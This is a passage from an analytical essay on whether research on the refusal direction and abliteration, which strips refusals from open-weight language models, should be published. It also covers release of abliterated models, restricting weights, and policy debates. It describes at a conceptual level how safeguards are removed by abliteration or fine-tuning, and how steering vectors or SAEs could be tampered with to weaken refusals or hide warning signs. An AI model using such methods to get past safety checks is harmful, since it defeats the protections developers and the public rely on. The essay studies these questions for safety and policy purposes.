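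This seems right about the refusal direction, but it doesn't follow that models would be safer if nobody understood them. Fine-tuning removes refusals even when the attacker doesn't know how they work. A complicated safeguard could be just as fragile, and its developer would be less likely to notice. Simple mechanisms also aren't always easy to remove. Yu and colleagues' ReFAT version of Llama 3 mostly kept refusing without the refusal direction, though an attacker might find other directions to remove.

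*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares recent open models with their predecessors and finds that the recent ones are not uniformly harder to modify. The refusal direction has been public for more than two years, but this has not made open models generally more resistant. That result weakens the argument that publication helps defenders. Developers may consider it pointless to defend against abliteration while fine-tuning can still remove refusals.

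The benefit to research is clearer. According to Nanda, the paper inspired at least some research at every frontier lab, and follow-up work included a Meta paper on guarding against the technique. The developer of a closed model can use such research without having to prevent strangers from editing the weights.

### Open publication and selective publication

Supporters of open publication argue that defenders need to know about weaknesses, and that attackers usually have easier methods than reading research papers. The evidence on abliteration supports the second claim less well than Arditi and colleagues expected. Attackers already had another method, but many people preferred abliteration once someone had made it convenient.

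Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered selective publication in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023). They were mainly concerned that understanding neural networks would help people build more capable ones faster than it would help make them safe. They argued that there is no general answer to whether to publish, because it depends mostly on how much a result advances alignment compared with capabilities.

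One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* questioned whether interpretability calls for special caution. They would withhold a result if there were a specific reason to think it dangerous, as scientists once did with some nuclear research, but they did not think interpretability was especially likely to produce such results.

Hobbhahn and Chan's test also works for jailbreaks if we replace the advance in capabilities with the help a finding gives attackers. By that test, publishing the refusal direction was probably the right choice, because fine-tuning already achieved the same result. The result would be different for a method that defeated a safeguard nothing else could defeat, such as a monitor that protects a closed model.

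Researchers can also tell the developer first and publish later. This can work well for a closed model, since the developer can retrain it or add a monitor before the findings come out. It works badly for an open model, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. A delay would then protect only models that are released later.

Researchers also have to decide what to release with a paper. Readers still have to apply the method themselves, while anyone who downloads a finished model can use it immediately. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* produced several modified models, with different restrictions on access. The modified Gemma 2 27B models stay private because Google's terms forbid attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". People can get the modified OLMo 2 32B models only by logging in to Hugging Face and sharing their contact details.

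OLMo 2 32B was the only base model for which the author had found no existing public version without refusals, so the usual argument for release, that a modified version was already available, didn't apply. The site requires a login but approves every request automatically, which creates a record of who has the weights without restricting who can get them. The login might discourage someone who doesn't want to leave a name. If the concern is about adding a new capability, the case for tighter control was strongest for the modified versions of OLMo 2 32B.

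Shared research tools pose a separate risk. Someone could tamper with a steering vector or SAE so that it weakens refusals or hides a warning sign, and a person who downloads it would see only a harmless label and a large file of numbers.

Arditi is no longer so sure about the consequences, and told Transformer that he feels "a bit torn" about abliterated models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool, has no such doubts. He regards AI models as tools and objects to a few companies deciding what they may answer. He told Michigan Public that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent. Someone who accepts that argument will count the spread of modified models as a benefit of publication, so better data on misuse wouldn't be enough to settle the disagreement.

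### Restricting weights instead of research

The refusal direction is much more dangerous if an attacker also has the model's weights. One could therefore publish the research and be more careful about releasing weights.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues see defenders as having an advantage in access. For an open model, that advantage lasts only until release. After that, an attacker can study the same activations, test changes in private, and keep any version that works. A published finding can therefore favour defenders if the model is closed and attackers if it is open.

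In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them after release. He opposed a ban on such models, arguing that barring American businesses from using them, as some US officials were reportedly considering for Chinese models, would do little to stop criminals. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

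A few days earlier, 77 organisations had signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Amodei agreed with the signatories that open models increase competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access to AI capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

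Developers of closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of their open competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that rules presented as safety measures could protect the largest companies from competition. These concerns are a good reason to examine how a testing rule would affect smaller developers, but they don't show whether the risk is real.

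Another objection is that restrictions can't work. A cybersecurity column in Lawfare calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends improving the security of government and private systems instead. This is reasonable for software, because organisations can patch their systems, though often slowly, but it is much less convincing for biology, where there may be no equivalent fix.

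Developers can also delay a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai postponed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, which can give defenders a head start. In Anthropic's later tests, the model complied with every harmful request after its restrictions were removed, which suggests that stronger refusals had little lasting value once people had the weights.

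After a release, the sites that host modified models have most of the remaining control. Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that Hugging Face acted against uncensored models only when it received complaints. Removing the original upload achieves little if copies exist elsewhere. Three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' survey, so action against the largest distributors should have more effect. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that copies of its models are still available.

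In April 2026, members of Congress watched a closed-door demonstration of models without safeguards, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). The presenters warned that extremists are increasingly using such models.

A developer who wants to release weights could also try to rely less on refusals. Michigan Public mentions early research in which filtering material about biological weapons out of the training data made models less likely to give harmful information. Removing the refusal direction can make a model answer, but it can't supply knowledge the model never learned. An attacker would have to add that knowledge through further training or provide it in the prompt, which is harder than abliteration. Filtering also removes some knowledge that is useful in medicine and research.
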